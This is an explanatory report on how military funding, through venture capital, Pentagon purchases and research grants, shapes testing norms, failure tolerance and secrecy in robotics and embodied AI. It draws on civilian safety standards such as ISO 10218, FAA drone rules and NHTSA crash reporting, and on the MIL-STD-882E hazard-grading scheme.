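# How defense funding shapes the safety culture of robotics and embodied AI

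## What is a safety culture, and how are civilian robots kept safe?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a drone, a vehicle or a humanoid robot. Armed forces and investors in the companies that supply them now pay for a large share of the work on such machines. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Their example from robotics is the commercial drones that soldiers have turned into weapons in the war in Ukraine.

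A company that serves both military and civilian markets, often with the same engineers and designs, may carry habits from one to the other. An army may reward a maker for getting a machine to the front in weeks, and forgive it when the machine fails there. If the maker then builds a warehouse robot the same way, warehouse workers bear the consequences. But a military customer may also insist on tests that no civilian buyer would have paid for, which benefits the same workers. How often each happens is a question about safety culture.

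### The idea and its origin

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident and expanded on it in a 1988 report. People in the industry took up the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

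That definition describes a good safety culture, so by that definition a plant whose managers cut corners has none. A neutral definition is more useful for comparing a drone maker with a maker of surgical robots. In this sense, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards when safety competes with speed or cost. Every organization has one, good or bad. The competition matters because almost everybody favors safety when it requires no sacrifice. The IAEA's group also thought it mattered, and wanted operators to state openly that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary.

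The group also expected that anyone who works near a reactor would respond to a description of safety culture by saying, "But this is what we do already." Because attitudes are hard to inspect, the group looked for visible signs of them and drew up well over a hundred questions for organizations to ask themselves. For example, do staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available? How often do production demands interfere with scheduled training?

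Most of those questions need access to the plant. In robotics an outsider can hope to observe about three things.

One part of a safety culture is the testing norm, which covers what tests a maker or buyer expects a machine to pass before people use it, and who must observe them. A company that runs ten thousand trials in its own laboratory has a different norm from one that runs a hundred in front of an inspector who can refuse approval. The IAEA's group wanted an independent examination of any special test or modification at a nuclear plant.

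Another is failure tolerance, or how often a machine may fail, and who may bear the consequences, before it stops being acceptable. This is easily confused with tolerance for people who admit mistakes, and a robotics company that says it embraces failure could mean either. The IAEA's group wanted very little tolerance for machine failure and a good deal for people who admit mistakes. It said managers should treat errors mainly as experience to learn from and, except in cases of gross negligence, should never punish them in a way that leads staff to hide them.

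Secrecy determines who can learn from a failure. The group expected regulators to publish reports on important safety problems and expected countries to exchange them. It also praised plants whose staff report errors that had no apparent consequences.

None of these measures is perfect. A company can run tests without taking safety seriously, as the IAEA's group warned, and a secretive company may be careful in ways outsiders can't see. Still, test rules, contracts and accident records leave evidence that attitudes mostly don't.

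### How civilian machines are kept safe now

Safety rules are most settled for robot arms in factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for them, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the installation around it, because an arm that is harmless behind a fence could kill someone if the fence were missing. The installer identifies the hazards of the particular job and guards against each, for instance with a sensor that stops the arm when somebody steps within reach.

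ISO revised its industrial robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2025 after nearly eight years of work (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). It was the first revision since 2011. The new text states requirements for functional safety (roughly, how reliably the protective controls must work) that the old one left implied. It adds new robot classes with corresponding test methods, and cybersecurity requirements where a breach could endanger people. It also incorporates a previously separate document on collaborative robots, which share their space with workers. An ISO standard has legal force only when a law, a regulator or a customer's contract refers to it.

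Existing safety standards leave a gap for walking robots. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance, and that the standard for personal care robots does not apply in industry. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, likewise found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. This assumption matters most in an emergency. Cutting the power is a good way to make a bolted-down arm safe, but a humanoid without power falls over, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

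The standard meant to fill the gap, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication before mid-2028 is unlikely. By June 2026, the draft had reached the stage of review by ISO's technical committee. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out household robots, military robots, and any robot whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator. If a company sold the same walking robot to a warehouse and to an army, the standard would apply only to the warehouse sale.

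Serbia's standards institute (ISS) opened a project in January 2026 to adopt the European version of the draft unchanged. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026) links it to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is legally binding on manufacturers. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade site Robot Today, says China has the only complete national standard written for humanoids. Chinese national standards are often voluntary, though, so a humanoid may not have to pass a test before it is sold there.

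People have weaker protection from robots at home than in factories. ISO is updating its twelve-year-old standard for personal care robots. The proposed text covers identifying hazards and assessing risks, but it contains no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes this gap in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Without limits, a maker can judge its own robot's risk acceptable, and there is no set threshold to check that judgment against.

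At the other extreme, an airliner design needs airworthiness approval, an authority's finding that it is safe to fly, before it can carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on the requirements with the maker, who then shows by analysis and testing that the design meets each one. Small commercial drones mostly don't need this approval because their pilots must keep them in sight. For drones that fly farther, the FAA proposed an intermediate set of rules, called Part 108, in August 2025. Makers would show that their drones meet FAA-approved industry standards and would receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a certificate. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA suggested a minimum of 150 flight hours without failure, over two phases of testing.

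Flying 150 hours without a failure is good evidence that a drone fails less than once every 50 hours, but weak evidence that it is much more reliable than that. If failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of seeing none in 150 hours is e^(−150λ), which drops below 5% once λ exceeds about 0.02, or one failure in 50 hours. To show fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours by flying alone, a maker would need about 30,000 hours without a failure. The FAA would have to get the rest of its assurance from the design standards and from limits on where the drone may fly.

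Even this is not yet in force. The FAA's deadline for the final rule is December 7, 2026, but the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July and was still doing so on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

US federal regulators mostly wait for faults in automated cars to appear on the road. No federal rule requires a self-driving system to pass a driving test, although some states require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has only begun to work on such a rule. Its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a request for comment on how to assess these systems, with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests to follow at some point. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan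 Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, has recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed.

NHTSA does require the companies named in an order first issued in 2021 to report crashes. They have five days if someone dies or goes to a hospital, if an air bag inflates, if a car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if a self-driving car needs a tow. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a monthly report, generally when the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or when the automated car hit something. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because it said reporting them would burden the industry. The IAEA's group would have wanted them included. NHTSA publishes the reports, but according to its *Standing General Order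 on Crash Reporting*, companies may ask it to withhold three items, including the account of what happened, and need not disclose how far their cars have driven. Without the mileage, readers cannot calculate a crash rate. The FAA's drone proposal is better on this point because operators would report flight data every month, along with losses of control and any property damage above $500.

The largest gap in the safety rules for civilian robots concerns humanoids and other walking robots. No US rule or ISO standard now in force sets a test that a humanoid must pass before it works beside people. General law still applies, so employers are responsible for dangerous workplaces and manufacturers for defective products.

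### Why armies and civilians judge safety differently

A military buyer who accepts more failures than a hospital would is not necessarily being careless.

Military and civilian robots put different people at risk. A drone that falls on a battlefield mostly endangers combatants, though civilians live in war zones too, while a delivery drone can fall on anyone. The FAA's proposal therefore sets tighter limits where the population below is denser and bans flights over large open-air gatherings.

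Those people have also agreed to different levels of risk. A volunteer soldier has accepted some danger and trains with the equipment, a conscript has accepted less, and a pedestrian has accepted none. Civilian rules do not always reflect these differences. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would in some circumstances require the pilot of a small plane that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone. The agency reopened public comment on that provision in January 2026.

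The harm from delay also differs between war and civilian life. More testing is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than people suffer while they wait. In a war, waiting can do great harm, because soldiers may die for lack of the machine, and an enemy who adapts can make a perfected drone useless by the time it arrives. In civilian life, waiting usually just costs money, but if an automated car really drives better than people do, another year of testing also leads to deaths that the car would have prevented.

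These reasons justify tolerating some military failures but not others. A cheap attack drone that misses one target in three may still be worth buying, but not one that explodes in the operator's hands one time in a thousand. The worry is that civilian robot makers may adopt the military's tolerance for failure where the reasons for it don't apply.

### How to tell whether a habit has crossed over

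Carry-over is the spread of military testing norms, tolerance for failure or secrecy practices into civilian products. It is hard to show, even though it is easy to suspect. A sound claim of carry-over has to meet three conditions.

First, the same practice must appear in both military and civilian work, and it must be specific enough to compare, such as releasing control software without outside review rather than just "moving fast." Second, the practice must have a way to spread between them, such as shared engineers, shared code, or a civilian regulator that accepts a military approval. Third, comparable firms without defense money must behave differently. If they follow the same practice, something else probably explains it.

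Suppose a company sells a four-legged robot to an army and a nearly identical one to warehouses. Every week, it sends the army and the warehouses the same new control software, which no outside laboratory has reviewed, and the army tries it out on exercises. The practices match, and there is a clear route between them because one team writes the code for both. But suppose also that five rival makers of warehouse robots have never had a defense contract, and four of them release software every week without outside review. Whatever led those four to do this, perhaps investors who reward speed, could also have led the first company to do it. The claim that defense funding caused the practice therefore fails the third test. It would have passed if four of the five rivals had waited for an outside laboratory to review each release.

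The third test can miss a real carry-over or suggest one that did not happen. It can miss one if the rivals copied the defense-funded company, because the companies would then look alike. Copying is plausible only if the rivals changed their ways later, so dates help to check for it. A pass is not proof of carry-over either, since companies that seek out military customers may already have been bolder than their rivals. The same three tests, with the same weaknesses, apply to the claim that defense money has made a civilian robot safer.

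## How much of robotics does defense money pay for, and what does it ask for?

Nobody publishes the share of all robotics work that defense money pays for. The money comes as venture capital, government purchases and research grants, and only venture capital has a usable worldwide total for robotics. Defense robotics received 29% of that total in 2025. For purchases and grants, the best figures cover only one country's budget or one university.

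### Venture capital

PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, counted about $27.6 billion of venture capital going into robotics in 2025, roughly twice as much as in 2024. Makers of defense and security robots received $8 billion of that, or about 29%, more than any other segment (Javaheri, 2026, *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*). PitchBook's growth rates imply that the defense share was about 24% in 2024.

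Drone makers raised $6.2 billion of the $8 billion. Makers of uncrewed boats and submarines raised $944 million, and makers of uncrewed ground vehicles raised $512 million. Excluding these drone makers, the defense share of robotics investment falls to about 8%. This figure is rough because PitchBook files some civilian drones under farming or delivery. Still, defense has a very large presence among drone startups and a modest one among other robotics startups.

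The boundaries between segments are also imprecise. PitchBook's list of deals for the last quarter of 2025 puts Generative Bionics, an Italian humanoid maker, under military drones. *Military technology is driving the global VC growth in robotics* (Bruno, 2026) groups Hadrian with industrial robotics, although Hadrian's automated factories make parts for aerospace and defense companies. A misfiled deal of $81 million hardly changes an $8 billion total, but the 29% figure is still approximate.

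Totals for "defense technology" are much larger. Venture capitalists put a record $37.9 billion into it across 269 deals in the third quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook data reported in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026). That is more than all of robotics raised in 2025, but the figure is not mainly about robots. Its size suggests that PitchBook used its broad definition, which includes companies whose main markets are civilian but whose products also have defense uses.

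Published totals for the same year differ several-fold because their definitions differ. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) gives PitchBook's broad total for 2025 and one from CB Insights, a competitor that also includes dual-use companies but classifies them by its own method. *逾百亿美元风投涌入国防科技领域，法德加速打造军工联合体* (TMTPost, 2026) gives a narrower PitchBook count.

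| Count | What it includes | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, broad (Ruitenberg) | Defense technology, including mainly civilian companies with defense uses | $49.1 billion |
| CB Insights (Ruitenberg) | Defense technology, including dual-use companies, by its own classification | $17.9 billion |
| PitchBook, narrow (TMTPost) | Drones, autonomous ships and battlefield AI | $9.95 billion |
| PitchBook, robotics (Javaheri) | Defense and security robots | $8 billion |

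If a company that earns 90% of its revenue from commercial customers raises $1 billion, a broad count may include the whole billion, even though the company would have raised most of it without defense customers. The broad total is therefore closer to an upper limit on the venture money with some exposure to defense customers. The narrow counts better show how much investors are betting on military robots. All of these counts are growing fast, and one narrow count had already reached $12.3 billion for 2026 by late June.

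American companies receive most of this money. According to CB Insights, US defense startups raised $14.2 billion in 2025 and European ones raised $2.48 billion, which was 14% of the world total. A single funding round can distort such comparisons. Anduril, a California maker of autonomous weapons and military software, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025, about as much as all of Europe's defense startups raised that year.

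Venture investment in European defense companies has since grown quickly. Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) puts defense at 11.1% of European venture investment. Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026), a blog post that draws on the data firm Dealroom, compares the $7.4 billion raised by September 20 with $2.6 billion in all of 2025. The post also reports that 47% of the money came from American investors and that seven very large rounds accounted for more than 85%. Any habits that come with American venture capital may therefore reach European robot makers too, but perhaps only a handful.

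Much less is known about China's defense spending on robotics. The government publishes its total military spending but not how much goes to robots, and its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and laboratories to serve the armed forces. PitchBook lists the Chinese startups Galbot, Robotera and Zelos, which were among the large deals of late 2025, under industrial, consumer and delivery robots, but those labels describe products and don't show everyone who pays for them. A low Chinese share in PitchBook's defense segment would therefore be weak evidence that China's military spends little on robotics.

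### Government purchases

In April 2026, the Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defenses against them in fiscal year 2027, though Congress may approve much less. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion of this was for a little-known office that tests and evaluates such systems. Executive Gov reported that the drone request was triple the previous year's spending.

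The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over a Biden-era program for buying thousands of cheap drones. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would have raised the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, an increase of about 240 times. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War requests $350 billion through reconciliation, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy."

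That money now looks unlikely to arrive. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in November that Congress was out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The Senate Appropriations Committee has drafted an ordinary spending bill instead, as *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in mid-November. The committee's *Defense, 2027* describes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones.

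The $75 billion and the $6.2 billion may not cover the same programs, so their ratio means little. The drop for DAWG alone is still severe, but an extra $3 billion would be 13 times its 2026 budget. The final amount could also be higher. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that in June the Pentagon was considering cuts to expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if reconciliation failed.

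The $6.2 billion for drones is only 1.3% of the $488.6 billion that the same bill provides for buying and developing weapons. For the companies, though, it is a large sum, nearly as much as venture capitalists invested in defense robots worldwide in 2025. A drone maker may therefore depend on the Pentagon far more than the Pentagon depends on it.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objected that one-time reconciliation money doesn't assure companies of the steady orders that lead them to invest in research and factories. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The same reasoning probably applies to safety, because a test range or a reliability laboratory pays off over years, and a company that expects one year of heavy orders has less reason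 to build one.

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange," according to a November 30 memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Winning the cost exchange means spending less than the enemy must spend in reply, for example by sending a drone worth a few thousand dollars against a vehicle worth millions. This gives makers a reason to leave out the spare motor or second sensor that would prevent a crash, provided the crash costs less than the part. That trade can make sense for a drone that flies once, but it makes much less sense for a machine that works around people for ten years.

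The command may not be able to buy much soon because its start-up money also depended on reconciliation, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

### From a research contract to a production order

A startup that wants to sell a robot to the Pentagon, say a 15-person company with a tracked robot that can map tunnels, usually has to win several contracts of increasing size.

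A company building a robot for tunnels might begin with the Small Business Innovation Research program, under which federal agencies reserve a small part of their research budgets for small companies. A "Phase I" contract, rarely worth more than about $300,000, pays for several months of studying whether the idea is feasible. To win one, the company needs a persuasive proposal and a military office that has a use for the robot, but the robot does not have to work reliably yet. If the study goes well, the company can compete for a "Phase II" contract of perhaps $2 million to build a prototype over about two years.

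The effects of these early contracts can depend on who defines the problem. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2025) studied an Air Force reform that let companies propose their own ideas instead of answering a detailed specification, comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made companies more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win later defense contracts outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional competition had no comparable effect on these outcomes, though it did help companies win more small-business contracts. Open competitions thus favor companies with products that civilians might also buy, and these companies can bring military habits into civilian robots most directly.

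The next step is often a prototype agreement, legally called an "other transaction," which is exempt from most of the government's usual purchasing rules. Congress intended these agreements mainly for projects in which small companies, or companies new to defense work, play a significant part. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, awards them through competitions. It posts a short description of a problem, companies reply with a few pages or slides, and those with the best replies pitch in person and then negotiate. The unit aims to sign within two or three months.

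Here the two sides largely negotiate how the prototype will be tested. They agree on what it must do, who watches and which milestones trigger payment. They might require the tunnel robot to map 500 meters without a radio link in front of a group of soldiers. They could also require it to stop within half a meter of a person, but the prototype law doesn't oblige them to. A company short of cash has a strong incentive to work on what the milestones cover and put off the rest.

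If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the company successfully completes its prototype project, the Pentagon can order the robot in quantity without holding another competition. This makes the prototype unusually valuable, since a rival with a safer robot a year later may never get to compete for the order. The law doesn't say how low the robot's failure rate must be for the project to count as successful. Once production starts, the customer cares most about price, quantity, delivery dates and performance. The robot may still have to pass separate military approvals and tests, which can be strict, before it reaches soldiers.

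Many companies never reach a production contract. Military services plan their purchases about two years ahead, so a successful prototype may have no production budget until long after its maker runs out of money. The industry calls this gap the "valley of death." Venture capital often keeps companies running through it, and some military programs encourage them to raise it. The Air Force's Strategic Funding Increase program, for example, adds to a company's research money when the company brings matching funds, which can come from private investors. Being good at raising money therefore helps a company win government contracts, which in turn help it raise more.

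The DAWG request was partly meant to shorten the process. It consists of research money, which the Pentagon can also use to buy modest numbers of finished machines. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force planning for the Joint Staff, told reporters that the aim was to buy capability in increments rather than settle permanently on one design. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the group's staff were already testing systems with companies and giving them "live feedback."

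Buying in small batches can make drones safer, because if soldiers find a dangerous fault in the first 20, the maker can correct it before building the next 2,000. But each new version also makes some of the earlier safety evidence out of date. Suppose 20 drones each fly for 10 hours without a failure. By the same calculation as for the civilian drone rule, those 200 hours give 95% confidence only that failures occur less than about once in 67 hours. If engineers then replace the flight controller, they must repeat much of the testing to regain even that confidence. A company can improve its drone ten times in a year and still know little about how often the newest version fails.

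### What investors reward

Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to become very large, so they pay for growth. Garfinkle reported that early-stage defense startups have sold shares at prices that value the company at 17 to 50 times its yearly revenue. If such a company matures into a manufacturer worth three times its revenue, that revenue must grow to about 6 to 17 times its original level for those investors to recover their money, even if the company never issues another share. A six-month delay for further testing would hurt such a company more than it would an old firm with steady profits.

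Investors also care increasingly about manufacturing. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights told Ruitenberg that defense startups would have to show in 2026 that they could turn funding into production at scale, and Javaheri called manufacturing scale "the next competitive battleground." This might improve safety somewhat, because mass production requires consistent parts and inspection, and a company that makes ten thousand identical drones will notice defects that a maker of fifty prototypes would miss. But a design fault it misses will be in all ten thousand drones.

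Some investors think people are investing in defense and robotics startups with too little discipline. Mina Faltas, the founder of Washington Harbour Partners, said in November 2026 that the market resembled 2021, a peak year for startup valuations, and that people were investing in defense and robotics without expertise in either. Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, described "tourist investors" who look more at who invested in the last round than at what a company can do. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, has called the prices of mid-stage defense startups "completely disconnected from reality." All three would benefit from lower share prices as buyers, though Stephens also benefits from high prices as an owner.

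If they are right, safety could suffer before any crash in prices. Investors who cannot judge a robot will not ask hard questions about its failure rate, and a maker that neglects testing will raise money as easily as a careful one. After a crash, companies short of cash might cut test staff, or the weakest might close. None of these investors offered evidence about accidents.

Robotics investors have also recovered little of their money so far. According to Javaheri, PitchBook recorded only $156.6 million from sales and stock listings of robotics companies in 2025, though this is an undercount because some prices were not disclosed. With so few profitable exits, companies depend on the next funding round, and a large military order is a good way to attract investors.

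Makers of warehouse robots face the same pressures from investors, but defense robot makers also sell to a customer whose orders can rise or fall by billions with one vote in Congress. Bruno notes that dual-use companies seem less risky to investors because they can also sell to civilians. So when military budgets fall short of expectations, investors have a reason to push a defense robot maker toward civilian customers, and its engineers will bring their existing methods with them.

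### How grants steer research

Research grants are much smaller than purchases, but they shape what future engineers learn. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites Congressional Research Service figures showing that the Pentagon accounted for 41.2% of US federal spending on research and development in 2022. Most of the Pentagon's share paid for developing prototypes and operational weapons systems. Less than 10% of it went to basic and applied research combined, and only about a quarter of that went to basic research.

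A small part of the Pentagon's budget can be a large share of a university's research funding. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading center of robotics research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. That figure covers the whole university, so the share in its robotics laboratories could be higher or lower.

To find out what the Pentagon asks of researchers, Widder and colleagues downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon, and then only those in PDF format, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programs from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose documents to read closely. They did not try to measure how common each pattern was.

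Researchers have found that the Pentagon often attaches military aims to "basic" research, which is supposed to have no particular application. In one fellowship call, it invites ambitious work without specific products in mind but requires a connection to long-term national security needs. In another, addressed to historically Black colleges, it asks for research on laser sensing and suggests that the work could help artillery find targets. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe their problems in military terms, and perhaps to think about them that way too.

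A second pattern, more directly relevant to safety, is that funding calls often praise a method and then name an obstacle to its use in realistic conditions, which further research must overcome. Widder and colleagues regard this mainly as a way to justify more spending. But it also funds research into why systems fail outside the laboratory, which civilian robots need too. In 2018, one call cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several calls excluded it altogether. At that time, some Pentagon research managers demanded more reliability than much of the technology industry did.

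Around 2020, funding calls began to treat the military use of AI as inevitable, though they still listed serious weaknesses. A 2020 call cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads as evidence for machine learning, although such cars were still in limited trials. In this case, optimism about a civilian technology seems to have influenced military research, while critics of defense funding usually worry about the reverse.

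The study doesn't compare these calls with similar ones from a civilian agency, such as the National Science Foundation, so it can't show how much of this is specific to the military. Civilian agencies also like to hear that research will be useful. The calls also don't show what researchers did with the money, and some surely put a paragraph about soldiers in the proposal and carried on with their own plans. Some evidence of a deeper effect comes from language technology, a neighboring field. Widder and colleagues cite earlier work by Gururaja and others, which found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to benchmarks (shared tests with numerical scores) changed that field's culture. For robots, a shared test could make claims easier to check, but researchers would also neglect hazards that the test doesn't score.

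*Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) measured how the language of 17,952 funded Estonian research projects from 2000 to 2019 changed after war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The funders included the Estonian state, the European Union and private bodies, so the study covers more than military grants.

The method converts each project's title and abstract into a list of word weights, with more weight for words that are frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. Gao and Ding did the same for 5,449 research abstracts about war, crises or technologies useful in them, and for 5,449 other abstracts from the same fields and years. To measure dual-use language, they took the average weights **p** of the relevant crisis abstracts and **n** of their matched counterparts, and computed a direction:

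**d** = (**p** − **n**) / ‖**p** − **n**‖

A project's score is the cosine of the angle between its word weights and **d**. A higher score means the project's vocabulary is more typical of dual-use research than of ordinary research in the same fields.

Dual-use scores rose faster after 2014 than the earlier trend would predict. Gao and Ding set a high-score threshold that 10% of projects had passed before 2014, and the share above it then grew by an extra 0.6 percentage points a year. Explicit language about war did not rise and may have declined slightly. Scores jumped around 2014 among larger projects but changed more gradually across projects in general. Computer science, energy and engineering changed most.

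Gao and Ding present this as an association, not an effect of the war. Their trend estimates rest on 20 yearly averages, and they did not compare Estonia with a country farther from Russia. Digital technology was also spreading through research everywhere in those years, which could explain some of the shift. The most useful finding may be that dual-use language grew without any increase in talk of war. If research can move toward military needs without mentioning them, labels and keywords are a poor guide to who the research serves.

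### Should civilian and military research be kept apart?

Some institutions try to keep civilian and military research separate. The European Union's main research program, Horizon Europe, pays only for work focused exclusively on civil applications, while the European Defence Fund pays for military research. Dozens of German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. Supporters of separation want to protect open publication, stop armies from setting the priorities of civilian research, and let researchers choose whether to contribute to weapons. In robotics, separation might also keep a military tolerance for failure out of laboratories that train civilian engineers.

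Weapons research is hard to separate from other military research. Carnegie Mellon distinguishes the two, but Widder and colleagues point out that it counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons work because the university did not mount a weapon on it. A rule based on a project's stated purpose would be similarly hard to apply to the Estonian projects.

Carnegie Mellon also requires, by default, that its researchers be free to publish military-funded work, a rule that is easier to check. Restricted work belongs in semi-autonomous units outside the academic departments, although departments can get exceptions. The rule does little for someone who objects to weapons in principle, but it may do more for safety than a ban on military money, because other engineers can learn from a published failure no matter who paid for the research.

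Economists have found that when governments fund less defense research, companies do less research of their own and productivity suffers. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and companies in France. Governments may fund industries that are already about to grow, so the economists used changes in defense research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics and less on an industry's prospects. A 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend about 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. The increase also raised productivity, and private research grew in the same industry abroad.

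This is good evidence against the view that military research merely takes engineers away from civilian work. It does not show that defense money does more good than the same amount from a civilian agency, so it does not settle whether to separate military and civilian research. The findings suggest private research would fall if a government closed a military robotics program and spent nothing in its place, but the loss might be small or nonexistent if the government moved the money to a civilian program.

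The economists also measured spending and productivity, not accidents. A robot maker that does more research because of a defense contract might spend the money on better collision sensors or on reaching the market six months earlier. Its choice depends a good deal on what its customers require before they accept the machine.

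## What must a robot pass before the US military fields it?

Under the Pentagon's traditional rules, a new weapon or aircraft reaches troops only after engineers have graded its hazards, an official has accepted the remaining risk in writing, and ordinary soldiers have tried it in realistic conditions. Aircraft also need a military airworthiness approval. Since mid-2025, the Pentagon has dropped some of these steps for small drones and shrunk the office that oversees the final tests.

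### How the military grades a hazard

The process starts with the Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and amended it in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Manufacturers must follow it when their contract requires it. Engineers list the ways a machine could hurt people or damage property, then grade each by how bad the resulting accident, or "mishap," could be and how likely it is during the machine's life.

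Slides from 2012 on the website of NDIA, a defense industry association, reproduce the categories. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost more than $10 million. At the other end of the scale, a "negligible" mishap does less than $100,000 of damage and costs nobody a day's work. A grid in the NDIA slides combines the two grades into a risk level:

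| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Consider a 40-pound surveillance drone whose motor controller sometimes fails in flight, so that the drone falls. From a height of 100 meters it could hit the ground at close to 100 miles per hour. That could kill somebody, so the hazard is catastrophic. Suppose the controller fails once in 200 flight hours, each drone flies 400 hours before the unit retires it, and one fall in 500 kills someone. The expected number of deaths per drone is:

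(1/200) × 400 × (1/500) = 0.004

An appendix to the standard suggests calling a mishap "occasional" if it has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100 chance of happening during an item's life. A hazard that is both catastrophic and occasional counts as High risk.

The engineers must then try to reduce the risk. Under the standard, they should remove the hazard through design if they can, then consider safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. A parachute that opens nine times in ten would cut the expected deaths to 0.0004 per drone. That falls in the "remote" band, which runs from one in a million to one in 1,000, so the risk becomes Serious. To reach Medium by lowering the probability alone, the engineers would have to cut it another 400-fold.

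An official must sign to accept the risk that remains. Under the policy quoted in the NDIA slides, the service's top acquisition official signs for a High risk, a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, signs for a Serious one, and the individual program's manager signs for Medium and Low. The parachute therefore moves the decision down one rank. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* explains that a representative of the drone's future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. If accidents in service show that the risk is greater than the engineers thought, an official must accept it again.

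No risk rating on the grid bars the military from fielding a machine. The procedure makes a named official responsible for each danger, and that official may accept it. The grid also gives little weight to lost hardware. If a $30,000 drone crashes on an empty range, the mishap counts as negligible, so existing rules already let the program manager accept the risk even if such crashes are frequent.

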